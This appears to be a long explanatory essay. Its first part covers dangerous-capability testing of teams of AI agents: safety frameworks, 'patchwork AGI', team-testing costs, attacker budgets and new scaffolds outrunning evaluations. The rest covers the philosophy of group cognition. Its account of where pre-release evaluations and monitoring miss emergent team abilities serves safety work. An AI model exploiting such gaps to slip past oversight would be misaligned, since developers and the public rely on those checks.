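Companies apply such standards through safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. An example framework by METR (2025), which draws on the Code, includes state-of-the-art elicitation, fixed points for repeating evaluations, and safety margins. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reported practice with the Code. The methods it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts per question in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both methods let a model use more computation, but neither requires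 agents to communicate.

### General ability spread across many agents

Tests of individual models may miss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. They call this "patchwork AGI".

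The argument starts from the fact that agents have different skills and tools. An agent that lacks a skill can pass the task to one that has it, or split it among several others. Delegating can also save money, because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents from different companies to find and use one another. As these links multiply, the network as a whole may become able to do nearly everything. This could happen suddenly if someone introduces much better software for distributing tasks.

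Because nobody would have to plan this, it might go unnoticed. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can routinely solve but their individual members can't. They would also measure how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities and watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information.

Whether a team's members "can't" solve a task depends on the baseline, since one agent with every tool in the network might solve it alone. In comparisons of mixed teams, adding weaker models often made a team worse than its strongest member, which also counts against the idea that very general ability could come from a patchwork of specialists. The argument for that idea dates from a time when most models could not complete three-hour software tasks. A single strong model can now direct a thousand copies of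 itself, and such a team seems a more likely route to very general ability.

The warning about oversight doesn't depend on the prediction about AGI. If a network gains a dangerous ability after its members are released, tests run before release will not have detected it, whether or not one well-equipped agent could have had the same ability. Tracking the most capable groups would also help with teams of copies of one model, which are easier to study because one company usually provides the model.

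### Can anyone test enough teams?

The most obvious objection to testing teams is that there are far too many of them. If a team has five roles and ten models are available for each, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, ways to fill the roles. Five agents also have 20 possible one-way channels between them, each of which can be open or closed, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of communication. Combining the two gives about 100 billion possible teams, not counting differences in prompts.

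Evaluators don't need to test every possible team, because one team's success is enough to show that a danger is real. Failures are weaker evidence, but they become more convincing if several well-designed teams stop improving at about the same level. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets instead of at a single one. Doing this, and also varying the size of the team, is the best way to see whether improvement has stopped. The table shows invented results for a dangerous task.

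| Total tokens | Separate runs succeed (%) | Team succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 | 15 |
| 100 million | 28 | 30 |
| 1 billion | 33 | 46 |

An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would conclude that communication makes the model less dangerous. At 1 billion tokens the team is 13 points ahead, and its score is rising by 16 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. A developer might decide that a 60% success rate is unacceptable and that a plausible attacker could use 10 billion tokens. If the trend continued, the team would reach 62% at that point, so the developer should act as if the model had crossed the threshold, even though no test has shown that it has.

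A safety margin is meant to make developers act before a test score reaches the threshold. Providers who sign the European Code must include a margin that allows for evaluations that understated a model's ability and for improvements after the assessment. The Code does not specify how large it should be. Developers can use a curve to choose the size, since they need a wide margin when the score is still climbing and a narrower one when it has levelled off. But extrapolating over team size is riskier than extrapolating over tokens, because a group's behaviour can reverse as it grows.

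Cost is a more serious obstacle. At public prices, the output tokens from the run in which 1,000 agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem would cost about $80,000. For a single task, repeating such a run ten times and giving agents working separately the same budget each time would cost about $1.6 million. That is too much for routine testing but may be reasonable for a few of the most serious dangers, especially if cheaper tests show that the team's score is still rising.

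Attackers have limited budgets too, so evaluators can stop at the amount an attacker could spend. The Code gives no figure for people who misuse a model, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe a serious non-state attacker as having about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. A million dollars would buy at most 25 billion output tokens from Fable 5.2, about 12 times as many as the second Fermat run used. A test with a few million tokens is therefore far too small for a developer concerned about such an attacker.

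The hardest objection is that teams can mix different companies' models, and no developer can test every combination. A developer may not even have access to its rivals' unreleased models. In a legal blog post, Anita Srinivasan (2026) notes that a lead agent often delegates work to agents from other companies. Work cited by Srinivasan and colleagues also shows that people can combine models that are each safe alone to do harm that neither would reliably do by itself.

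How far a team of agents can be tested depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes three situations: one organisation runs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation that runs the whole team can test it. Organisations that share an environment could make joint tests a condition of entry. On the open internet, nobody can test the team in advance, because it does not exist until the agents meet.

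Public bodies could test some teams that combine different companies' models. The AI Security Institute is well placed to do this because it already tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the same scaffold, and Anthropic gave it a version of Mythos Preview to evaluate. The European Commission could use its power to demand access for the same purpose. A developer acting alone could use a stand-in for a rival's model, such as a version of its own model without the usual safeguards. This would give some idea of what the released model adds to a team with a partner that has fewer safeguards, but it would miss skills that only the rival's model has.

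Even a thorough evaluation becomes outdated when someone improves the scaffold, as Cursor did when it redesigned its swarm. Under the Code, providers must update their risk assessment if a model gains new tools, can use more computing power or becomes part of substantially different systems. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months.

This works well for scaffolds that developers build themselves, because they can test a change before releasing it. But outsiders who find a better way to organise a team don't need to tell anyone. The Code suggests watching public forums and software repositories for new patterns of use, which may reveal popular scaffolds but not private ones. If a new scaffold makes a model dangerous, a developer that provides the model only through its own servers can restrict access. A developer that has published the weights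 can't take them back, so its safety margin has to cover scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

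## The parity principle and its extension to groups

Capability evaluations do not show whether a team of agents itself thinks. Philosophers who believe that some groups think often start from the case of a person using a tool. Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that the tool can be part of the person's thinking, and later writers extended their argument to groups.

### Otto's notebook

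One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into a structure below. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant seems to be as much a part of the player's thinking as mental rotation is. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the head.

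Clark and Chalmers conclude that a process outside the head is cognitive if we would readily call it cognitive inside the head, which is known as the parity principle. The process need not be conscious, since people retrieve memories and understand language largely through unconscious processes.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example applies similar reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes new information in it. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook guides his actions just as memory guides Inga's.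 If Otto had a twin with an identical brain who had written "51st Street", the twin would walk to 51st Street, so the difference between their beliefs would lie in their notebooks.

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that help determine whether a notebook counts as part of its owner's mind: he consults it whenever it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts the information automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past. They consider the last feature debatable. For most people, the internet probably lacks several of these features.

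The progress notes in Carlini's compiler project come fairly close to Otto's notebook, since each new agent relied on them in much the same way. But other agents had written many of the notes, so an agent often relied on information it had never itself accepted.

Another person can also do what the notebook does. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered people's names for him. They think such cases require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. Even then, the extended memory belongs to one person. Wooden's mind may include some of what his wife remembers, but this does not make the couple a third thinker, so group cognition needs a further argument.

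### The social parity principle

*Recognizing group cognition* (Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, 2010) extends the parity principle to groups. Its social parity principle, as Ludwig quotes it, applies when a group tackles a task in a way that "would be accepted as a cognitive process" if it happened inside one person's head. In that case, the group itself is carrying out the process, rather than one member with help from the others.

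Theiner, Allen and Goldstone do not try to define cognition in general. They take capacities that psychologists already study in individuals, such as memory and problem solving, and ask whether the same models also work for groups. They expect group cognition to have three further marks:

- **Non-aggregation.** The group's capacity depends on how its members interact, and is not a simple sum of what they can do.
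- **Division of roles.** Members do different parts of the cognitive work, and this organisation explains the group's capacity.
- **Explanatory value.** Describing the group as a cognitive system helps to explain its behaviour.

These marks are not enough to prove group cognition, and Ludwig notes that Theiner, Allen and Goldstone do not claim they are. Waves in water depend on how the parts interact, and co-authors who write separate chapters divide their work, but neither is an example of group cognition. According to Ludwig, their argument also assumes that a group's ability to solve problems is evidence of group cognition if it differs from the abilities of every member.

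### Lawns, colours, numbers and radios

In their first case, people coordinate without a shared goal. People who cross a lawn wear down the grass, and later walkers tend to follow the trail because it is easier, even if it is not quite the shortest way. Unused trails grow over. Biologists call coordination through traces in the environment stigmergy, a term Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced to describe social insects. In a computer simulation, trails formed a network close to the shortest one connecting every destination when they were easy to see but faded quickly.

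Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem. Suppose four buildings stand at the corners of a square with sides of 100 metres. Paths along three sides total 300 metres, and two diagonals total about 283. The best network is about 273 metres long and has two junctions inside the square. Someone walking between opposite corners has to go about 158 metres instead of 141 along a diagonal, so the best network for the group is not the one each walker would choose. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone use the case to show that a group can solve a problem that no member knows about. Ludwig makes the obvious reply that nobody was trying to solve it.

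In the network colouring game, the players share a goal. Each player controls one point in a network and must choose a colour that no neighbouring point has. Groups usually succeeded, but they found a network in which a few points have most of the links harder than a ring. They also finished faster when players could see only their neighbours' colours. If the group's ability came straight from its members' abilities, giving each member more information should have helped. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone conclude that the ability depends on features of the group, such as the shape of its network. They add that one person solving the same problem would have to plan, undo earlier choices and keep track of several constraints, which everyone would call thinking.

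The number-guessing game is a human version of the one Riedl's agents played, in which the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The players were 106 people in 18 groups. Unlike Riedl's agents, they could see one another's numbers, and in one version they also learned how far off their total was. Over repeated games, some players came to react strongly to the feedback while others hardly changed their numbers, and groups with a greater mix of the two improved more.

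The game is meant to show that a group can develop distinct roles without anyone assigning them. But smaller groups did better, and Ludwig notes that a single player who knew the size of each error would need at most two rounds. As with Riedl's agents, the game doesn't show an ability that individuals lack.

The last case is transactive memory, in which members of a group remember different things and also know who knows what. Groups whose members had learned together to assemble a radio did better than groups whose members had trained separately. A memory system has to store information from experience, make it available later and use it to handle similar situations better. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone argue that such groups meet these requirements, so a group can have memory, a standard example of a cognitive capacity.

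Transactive memory is probably the strongest of these cases, because the members share a goal and the group's success depends on who holds which information. It may still fall short of a group mind. In *How to Argue for Group Cognition*, an online discussion of a later paper, Theiner (2012) ranked three claims from weakest to strongest: that a group is a cognitive system, that it carries out cognitive processes, and that it has cognitive states, such as beliefs. Systems that distribute cognition may not always support the strongest claim.

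Earlier in the same discussion, the philosopher Bryce Huebner argued that a convincing case needs an account of where information enters the group, how its parts connect and where the processing happens. His *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* offers a limited defense of transactive memory, drawing on research into people's memory for particular events. Teams of agents would suit the kind of account Huebner wants, because a scaffold can record every message and every text that an agent reads.

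### "If" and "only if"

The parity principle can admit a process as cognitive, but it can't exclude one. Excluding processes requires the converse principle:

- **Parity principle:** a group process is cognitive *if* it would be cognitive in one head.
- **Converse principle:** a group process is cognitive *only if* it would be cognitive in one head.

The table shows which combinations each principle allows.

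| In one head, the process would be | In the group, it is | Parity principle | Converse principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Cognitive | Allows this | Allows this |
| Cognitive | Not cognitive | Rules this out | Allows this |
| Not cognitive | Cognitive | Allows this | Rules this out |
| Not cognitive | Not cognitive | Allows this | Allows this |

Neither principle entails the other. Someone can accept the converse and reject parity if they believe that only individuals think, or do the opposite if they believe that groups also think in ways of their own.

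Clark and Chalmers's parity principle and the social parity principle each give a sufficient condition for a process to be cognitive, not a necessary one. They don't imply that a group process is cognitive only if something like it happens in individuals. Ludwig defends a different necessary condition, that a system solves a problem only if it represents the problem as its own and intentionally tries to solve it. This condition excludes the walkers on the lawn without comparing them to a single mind.

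Treating the head and the world equally can also make the mind smaller. Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's suggestion that a person's memory is, in effect, an external resource that the real inner processes search. His view would put both Otto's notebook and Inga's memory outside the mind. Clark and Chalmers reply that this would leave too little of the mind for most people's tastes. Parity therefore leads to group cognition only for someone who already counts the same process as cognitive when it happens in one head.

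### Voting, markets and peer review

The converse is hardest to apply to processes that seem to need several people, such as voting. Suppose five people vote on which line of a proof contains an error. One person could check the proof on five different days and accept the most common answer, which would surely be a way of thinking about the proof. But the five checks would be less independent than five people's, so it isn't clear that this is the same process as the vote.

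The counterpart of a vote might instead be a process inside the brain. *The multiple, interacting levels of cognitive systems (MILCS) perspective on group cognition* (Goldstone and Theiner, 2017) sets out a framework for the cognitive capacities of both individuals and groups. The mechanisms it considers include lateral inhibition, in which options suppress one another until the most attractive one wins, and the gradual accumulation of evidence. If mechanisms like these count as the one-head version of a vote, voting meets the converse's condition. Whether they count depends on how closely the two versions have to match.

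Some voting rules resemble individual reasoning more closely. Suppose three reviewers judge whether a lemma is true and whether a proof applies it correctly.

| Reviewer | Lemma true? | Applied correctly? | Proof sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group that votes on every question contradicts itself. If it votes only on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from them, it accepts the proof, although two of its three members reject it. In a single person, this would be an ordinary inference from two premises. Theiner counts rules of this kind as more emergent than simply pooling independent judgments. The pooled judgments of large crowds may be accurate, but largely because the members don't influence one another, so little of the accuracy comes from how the group is organised.

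It is harder to imagine a market as a process inside one head. A price can reflect what thousands of traders know, even if each of them knows very little. *Collective Cognition*, a reading list that ranges from animal groups to election forecasts, includes Friedrich Hayek's essays on how societies use scattered knowledge. The equivalent in one head would be a mind whose parts have their own money and bet against one another for profit. People don't seem to think like that, but if neuroscientists discovered that brains produced forecasts this way, we would probably call the process cognitive. Under the converse, whether we call markets cognitive would then depend on a guess about how we would describe very strange brains.

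Moving peer review into one head changes the process. A reviewer is useful partly because they don't know what the author meant to write, so they notice gaps in the argument on the page. An author who reviews their own paper can't forget what they meant. Checking one's own work is cognitive, but it is a different process from the peer review that the converse was meant to be applied to.

The best argument for the converse is that something must limit what counts as cognition. Ludwig cites the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who object to treating everything that contributes to intelligent behaviour as cognition. Many chemical processes in the brain are necessary for intelligent behaviour, but it doesn't follow that each is cognitive. Similarly, an office's heating helps the staff think, but the converse gives a reason not to count it as part of the office's thinking, because keeping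 a brain warm isn't thinking either.

The best argument against the converse is that it judges every other system by what an individual mind can do. A similar rule for choirs would count their sound as music only if one singer could produce it. That would exclude harmony, which is the main reason to have a choir. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone call people who rule out group cognition in advance "demergentists", and argue that such people must explain why cognition should be confined to one level of organisation.

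The converse of the parity principle says that a group process is not cognitive if it would not look like thinking in one head. This is more useful as a warning than as a strict rule, since there may be some other good reason to call the process cognitive. The warning applies more strongly to states such as belief and understanding, because we learned what those words mean mainly from individuals. A group state that resembles no individual's belief should probably be called something else.

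### One model in every role

Moving a group process into one person's head is only a thought experiment, but researchers can carry out part of it with language models. This is possible because the model that plays each member of a team in a separate context can also play all of them in one conversation. In practice, one agent can already hold more than one role. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) lists judges and summarisers among the common roles in debates and notes that one agent may fill both.

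Moving a team into one context can help or hurt its performance. In the closest experiment to the philosophers', reported in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a single conversation roughly matched separate agents overall but scored 3.7 points lower on HotpotQA with one team design. In a further test with a small open model, Qwen-3 8B, the same design scored 86.8% on a set of programming problems with separate calls and 90.5% in one conversation. The model read about 40% more text in the single conversation because each role could see what the earlier roles had written.

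The study also included MultiPersona, in which one model plays several collaborating characters. On five of six tests with GPT-4o mini, its score matched that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning to one decimal place. Agreement so exact may be the result of a copying error. If the figures are right, adding characters made no difference on those tests.

Putting every member into a single conversation also removes the barriers between them, much as having one person do every job in peer review does. In the debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one agent reads the supporting documents and looks for the exact answer, while a sceptic looks for weak reasoning. Agents without access to the documents rely on the debate so far. If one model played every role in a shared context, the sceptic would see the documents too. Tran and Kiela told their debaters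 to reason privately and pass on only an answer, so a single conversation that included the reasoning would also be a different process from their debate.

These barriers matter less when everyone starts with the same information. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) examined groups of two or three models discussing 50 questions from a public opinion survey. Members changed their chosen option in only about 4% to 5% of turns. Making one member disagree had little effect on the others' choices. They said they leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of cases but changed their option in only 7.7%, compared with 6.4% without the intervention. The paper recommends giving members different information or tools, but leaves testing this to future work. Opinions may also be harder to change than answers to questions with a demonstrable solution.

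A poor result in one context would not show that a single model can't carry out a process, because the model may be bad at some of the roles. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the model Pixtral played both sides of a debate and the judge, and did worse on two tests than when it answered alone. On one of those tests, Claude did worse than Pixtral when each answered alone, but better when each played all the roles in a debate. Playing a role well seems to be partly a separate skill from solving the problem.

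### Societies of thought

Some single models may already produce something like a debate without anyone assigning roles. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) claims that these texts resemble conversations between people with different views, and that this partly explains why the models reason well.

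One study compared reasoning models with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. A separate model classified their texts by signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, and conflicts between perspectives. After adjusting for length, texts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those by its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Changes of perspective were 21.3 points more common. The classifying model also identified different "voices" within a text, including five in one chemistry problem, among them a critical checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

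These measurements don't show that there was more than one thinker. The judge counted phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right" as conflict between perspectives, but people say the same thing to themselves when they notice a mistake. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it attributed 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't show whether the judge would identify several speakers in text written by one person.

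Kim and colleagues also altered the internal activity of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 as it played Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it, accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher when they strengthened a random conversational pattern than when they strengthened a random one unrelated to conversation.

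This is good evidence that something connected with conversational language improves the model's reasoning, but weaker evidence that a simulated group does. The change also made the model check its results and set intermediate goals more often. In a statistical analysis, such habits accounted for about a fifth of the improvement. The rest might come from an exchange between perspectives or from unmeasured habits.

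In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format. It increasingly asked itself questions and contradicted itself. They also gave some models examples of dialogues before this training, and gave others examples of a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps of training, the version of Qwen-2.5-3B that had seen dialogues was right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the other. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Dialogue therefore seems to be a useful form of reasoning, at least for small models and simple arithmetic. But a Qwen model that had seen no examples eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

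Kim and colleagues decline to say whether such a text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. Their results fit both descriptions.

### What counts as one head

Applying either principle to language models requires deciding what corresponds to the head. If it is the weights, a team of copies of one model is already in one head, and there is nothing to move into it. If it is the context, each conversation is a separate head, and a machine that switches between the agents' contexts is still running a group. The context seems closer to what the philosophers have in mind, since it determines which information is available together. But no feature of a model corresponds exactly to the boundary of the skull, and a person can't switch heads the way a machine switches contexts.

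Experiments could still show that a team and a single context use the same process. Matching scores would not be enough, because different processes can reach the same answers. Researchers could make the same change to both, for example by removing the sceptic or replacing its objections with irrelevant text. If the team and the single context then made similar mistakes on the same problems, it would be reasonable to conclude that they use the same process. Anyone who called that process cognitive in the single context would need a good reason not to call it cognitive in the team.

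But no such experiment could show that the process is cognitive. Otto's case is persuasive because everyone agrees that Inga has a belief about the museum, whereas people disagree about whether a language model working alone thinks or believes anything. Someone who denies that it does can accept every result about teams and single contexts, apply the parity principle consistently, and conclude that the team doesn't think either.

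## Objections to group cognition and the replies

Philosophers disagreed about group minds long before language models existed. *Recognizing group cognition* extended the parity principle to groups, and Ludwig published a reply in 2015. Ludwig accepts that a system of several thinkers could in principle be a thinker itself, but denies that anyone has shown this of an existing group.

The dispute is about states with intentionality, which are states about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. Tree rings carry information about the tree's age, but they don't represent it the way a belief does. Marks on a map represent roads, but only because people have given them that meaning, so their intentionality is derived. In Ludwig's sense, a group thinks only if it has representations and goals of its own that don't depend on an outsider's interpretation.

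### Who lifted the piano?

The statement "We solved the crossword" seems to describe something called "we" that did the solving. People solve problems intentionally, so it may seem to follow that the group has an intention. Ludwig replies that this misreads the sentence. "We lifted a piano", for example, can mean two things:

- **Separately:** for each of us, there was an event in which a piano went up, and that person brought it about.
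- **Together:** there was one event in which a piano went up, and each of us helped to bring it about.

"We lifted it" can mean that each of us lifted it separately, or that there was one lift to which each of us contributed. The two readings differ only in whether "each of us" or "there was an event" comes first, and neither mentions a lifter other than the individual people. "We solved the crossword" likewise means that there was one event of solving it, to which each of us intentionally contributed.

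Ludwig then turns to the network colouring game, and takes Theiner, Allen and Goldstone's argument about it to be:

1. A group did something.
2. An individual who did the same thing would have needed a certain property.
3. Therefore, the group has that property.

If a group does something that an individual could do only with a certain ability or feature, it doesn't follow that the group itself has it. One person would need enormous arms to lift a piano, but four people can lift one without any of them, or the group itself, having such arms. Similarly, a single agent might have to understand several chapters of a long proof to find the error in it, but a team could find it without any member, or the team itself, understanding them all.

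Ludwig's account faces the difficulty that not everyone in a successful group contributes. If eleven of twenty agents vote for the right line of a proof, the other nine did nothing to find it. Ludwig could count voting as a contribution, or require contributions from only some members, without introducing an extra thinker.

The analysis shows that a team's success does not imply a group thinker, but it does not rule one out. Ludwig therefore adds that a group thinker would explain nothing. When people who trained together assemble a radio, their individual skills and memories and the way they prompt one another fully explain how they do it. If nobody remembers every step, the knowledge is spread among them, as the design of a house may be spread across separate blueprints for each floor.

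Defenders of group cognition can object that Ludwig's explanation leaves out organisation. On HiddenBench, the same four agents did far better when only the rules for exchanging facts changed. But Ludwig's explanation already includes the members' interactions, so it also predicts that changing those rules would affect the result. Experiments like this can show that organisation affects performance without showing that the organised group thinks.

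### A relay of lifetimes

Doing something that no member could do alone is not enough to show that a group thinks. Ludwig imagines a problem so hard that one person spends a lifetime on it and gets only part of the way. A second person spends another lifetime continuing the work, and a third finishes it. None of them could have solved it alone, but they were never alive at the same time, and at every moment only one of them was thinking.

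The compiler project resembled this relay because each agent continued from what earlier agents had left in the repository. Replaying a whole team on one machine would resemble it even more closely, since only one agent would be active at a time. Anyone who believes the original team thought as a group must either say the same of an exact replay or explain why it matters that the agents ran at the same time.

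A defender could require members to influence one another in both directions. That would exclude Ludwig's relay, in which the third person can't affect the first, but not the replay, in which messages still pass back and forth between the saved contexts.

The parts of a thought probably don't have to happen close together in time, either. Someone can work on a problem for thirty years, with long breaks. Ludwig could answer that the same person exists throughout, but a university can also continue to exist after all its original members are gone. The relay is a good reason not to infer a group thinker from an unusual achievement, but a weaker reason to deny that a process spread over many lifetimes could be cognitive.

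### When are two processes the same?

Under the parity principle, a group process is cognitive if the same process would be cognitive inside one head. Ludwig argues that the principle fails whichever way we understand "the same process".

The principle is false if it treats two processes as the same whenever they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. On that reading, a group that colours a network correctly carries out the same process as a person who does so, regardless of what happens in between. This is a crude form of behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of behaving in certain ways. Ludwig cites the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a vast list. Its replies could match a person's, but it would not be working anything out.

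Suppose instead that the inner workings must also match. A person colouring a ring with an even number of points may notice that two alternating colours will do. A group can reach the same pattern without representing the whole ring, because each player just responds to their neighbours. To apply the principle, we would have to imagine this process inside one head, perhaps carried out by tiny independent players, and its owner might not be thinking about the puzzle at all. We would call the process cognitive only if we already had a reason to, so imagining it in a head would add nothing.

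One reply is that the principle was never meant to identify cognition by itself. It can still guard against prejudice about where cognition happens, such as calling a method "reasoning" when a person uses it and "mere bookkeeping" when a team does. This use is reasonable, but it only removes an objection to group cognition and provides no positive evidence for it.

### Describing the method

Another reply is that Ludwig overlooks the method a system uses, a level of description more detailed than its inputs and outputs but less detailed than its complete inner workings. For example, one program may sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. The two programs produce the same output by different methods. A group of clerks with index cards could use either method, although they are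 physically very different from a computer chip. If a group and a mind use the same method, it seems fair to say that they carry out the same process.

Ludwig anticipated this reply. He argued that memory and problem solving, the capacities Theiner, Allen and Goldstone discuss, ordinarily involve states that are about something, and that a shared method doesn't guarantee such states. He also argued that their examples included no detailed model that psychologists had developed for individuals and then shown to fit a group.

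Goldstone and Theiner partly answered the second point in 2017 by applying two such models to both individuals and groups. One is lateral inhibition between competing options. Scientific American describes an example from a honeybee experiment in which two groups of scouts, marked yellow and pink, supported different proposals. Bees from each group head-butted bees from the other, apparently as a signal to stop.

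A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose 52 scouts support one site and 48 support another, and each side loses scouts equal to half the other side's number in every round. The numbers are 28 and 22 after one round and 17 and 8 after two, and after three only the first side has supporters. If each side instead loses scouts equal to one-tenth of the other's number, the decision takes 17 rounds. The same calculation can describe two options competing in one brain, with levels of nerve activity in place of scouts.

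The other model is evidence accumulation, in which someone keeps adding up evidence until one option is far enough ahead. Suppose each clue independently points to the right one of two answers with probability 0.6, and a person decides when one answer leads by k clues. The decision is then correct with probability

1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)^k)

Requiring a lead of three gives 77% accuracy after about 8 clues on average, and requiring a lead of five gives 88% after about 19. A committee whose members vote one at a time, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, would have the same trade-off between speed and accuracy if it stopped at the same lead.

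These parallels are real and useful. In a review of collective decision-making, Bose and colleagues (2017) argue for "deep parallels" between the decisions of individuals and groups. But these methods are too common for their use to prove that something thinks. Cells in an embryo also use lateral inhibition, to stop their neighbours from becoming the same type of cell. A short program that counted votes from separate model runs until one answer led by three would match the evidence-accumulation model perfectly.

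Evidence-accumulation models can also explain a group entirely through its members. Tump, Deffner and colleagues (2023) recommend them, along with models of learning from rewards, in *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* because they can link individual thinking to group outcomes. If a person treats a neighbour's choice as one more clue, the model may predict how a mistake spreads through a crowd without assuming that the crowd itself accumulates evidence.

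*As One and Many*, a simulation study, comes closer to modelling the group as a single agent. Simulated agents worked together on a task like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The study fitted the same type of model to the individuals and to the group. One parameter measured how consistently an agent picks the action it expects to be best. When every member had the same value for this parameter, the group had that value too. This shows that one type of model can describe behaviour at both levels, but it doesn't answer Ludwig's objection, because a system can behave as if it had expectations without having any.

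There is a level of description between Ludwig's two options, and it avoids behaviourism. Describing a group at this level can show that it shares a mechanism with a mind. But to conclude that the group thinks, we would also need to know that this mechanism is enough for thinking, or that the group has whatever else thinking requires.

### Three inspectors and a bridge

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can be agents. On their account, an agent represents the world, has motivations, and can act on the basis of both. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) contrasts this with accounts based on shared intentions and joint commitments, because a group can meet List and Pettit's conditions even if its members lack shared beliefs or desires.

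Consistency matters in their account because a group that accepts contradictory claims can hardly act on them. The three reviewers whose votes on a proof contradicted one another faced what List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. In a more striking version with one more question, three inspectors must decide whether to open a bridge, which is safe only if its foundations, deck and cables are all sound.

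| Inspector | Foundations sound? | Deck sound? | Cables sound? | Open the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a group of inspectors votes on whether each of a bridge's three parts is sound and whether to open the bridge. Each inspector's votes are consistent, but the group can vote against opening the bridge even though a majority judges each part sound. If the group instead bases its decision on the votes about the parts, it opens a bridge that every inspector considers unsafe.

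List and Pettit take cases like this to show that a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments on the same question. The unanimous "no" in the last column doesn't even determine the group's verdict, because if all three inspectors thought that only the foundations were unsound, they would again all vote against opening, but the group would keep the bridge closed. A group that handles such conflicts well can therefore have a consistent view of its own, and List and Pettit think that it can be a genuine agent.

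By this standard, some teams of language models look more like agents than others. Members of the first successful Fermat team used their shared record to choose their next steps, and Lean's checks kept most contradictions out of the record. That team seems to have had a representation, a goal and a way of combining them. Cursor's old swarm, whose planners duplicated one another's work, is much harder to describe as having one view of its project.

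However, List and Pettit's standard for agency is easy to meet. A chess program also represents the position, aims to win and chooses moves accordingly, yet many people would hesitate to say that it thinks. Someone could therefore accept that the Fermat team was an agent by that standard and still agree with Ludwig that nobody has shown it had thoughts. Ludwig could also compare the team's record to a map, because the record got its meaning from the agents and people who used it.

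### Are group beliefs really beliefs?

List also argues from social science, where theories of markets explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. If these are our best theories, List argues, we should provisionally accept that such beliefs and desires exist. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, replies that two things can share a name without being the same kind of thing. People call two different minerals "jade", and a firm's "belief" may likewise differ in kind from a person's.

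Rupert asks whether a human belief and a firm's belief belong to the same natural kind, a category that plays a real part in scientific explanations. List and Pettit are functionalists, who define a mental state by its role in a larger system. A human belief interacts with perception, memory, hope, fear, dreams and much else. A firm's belief about prices may guide its purchases in a similar way, but this is only a small part of what a human belief does. If we describe belief in enough detail to explain human behaviour, firms probably don't have it, and a description loose enough to include firms may not explain much.

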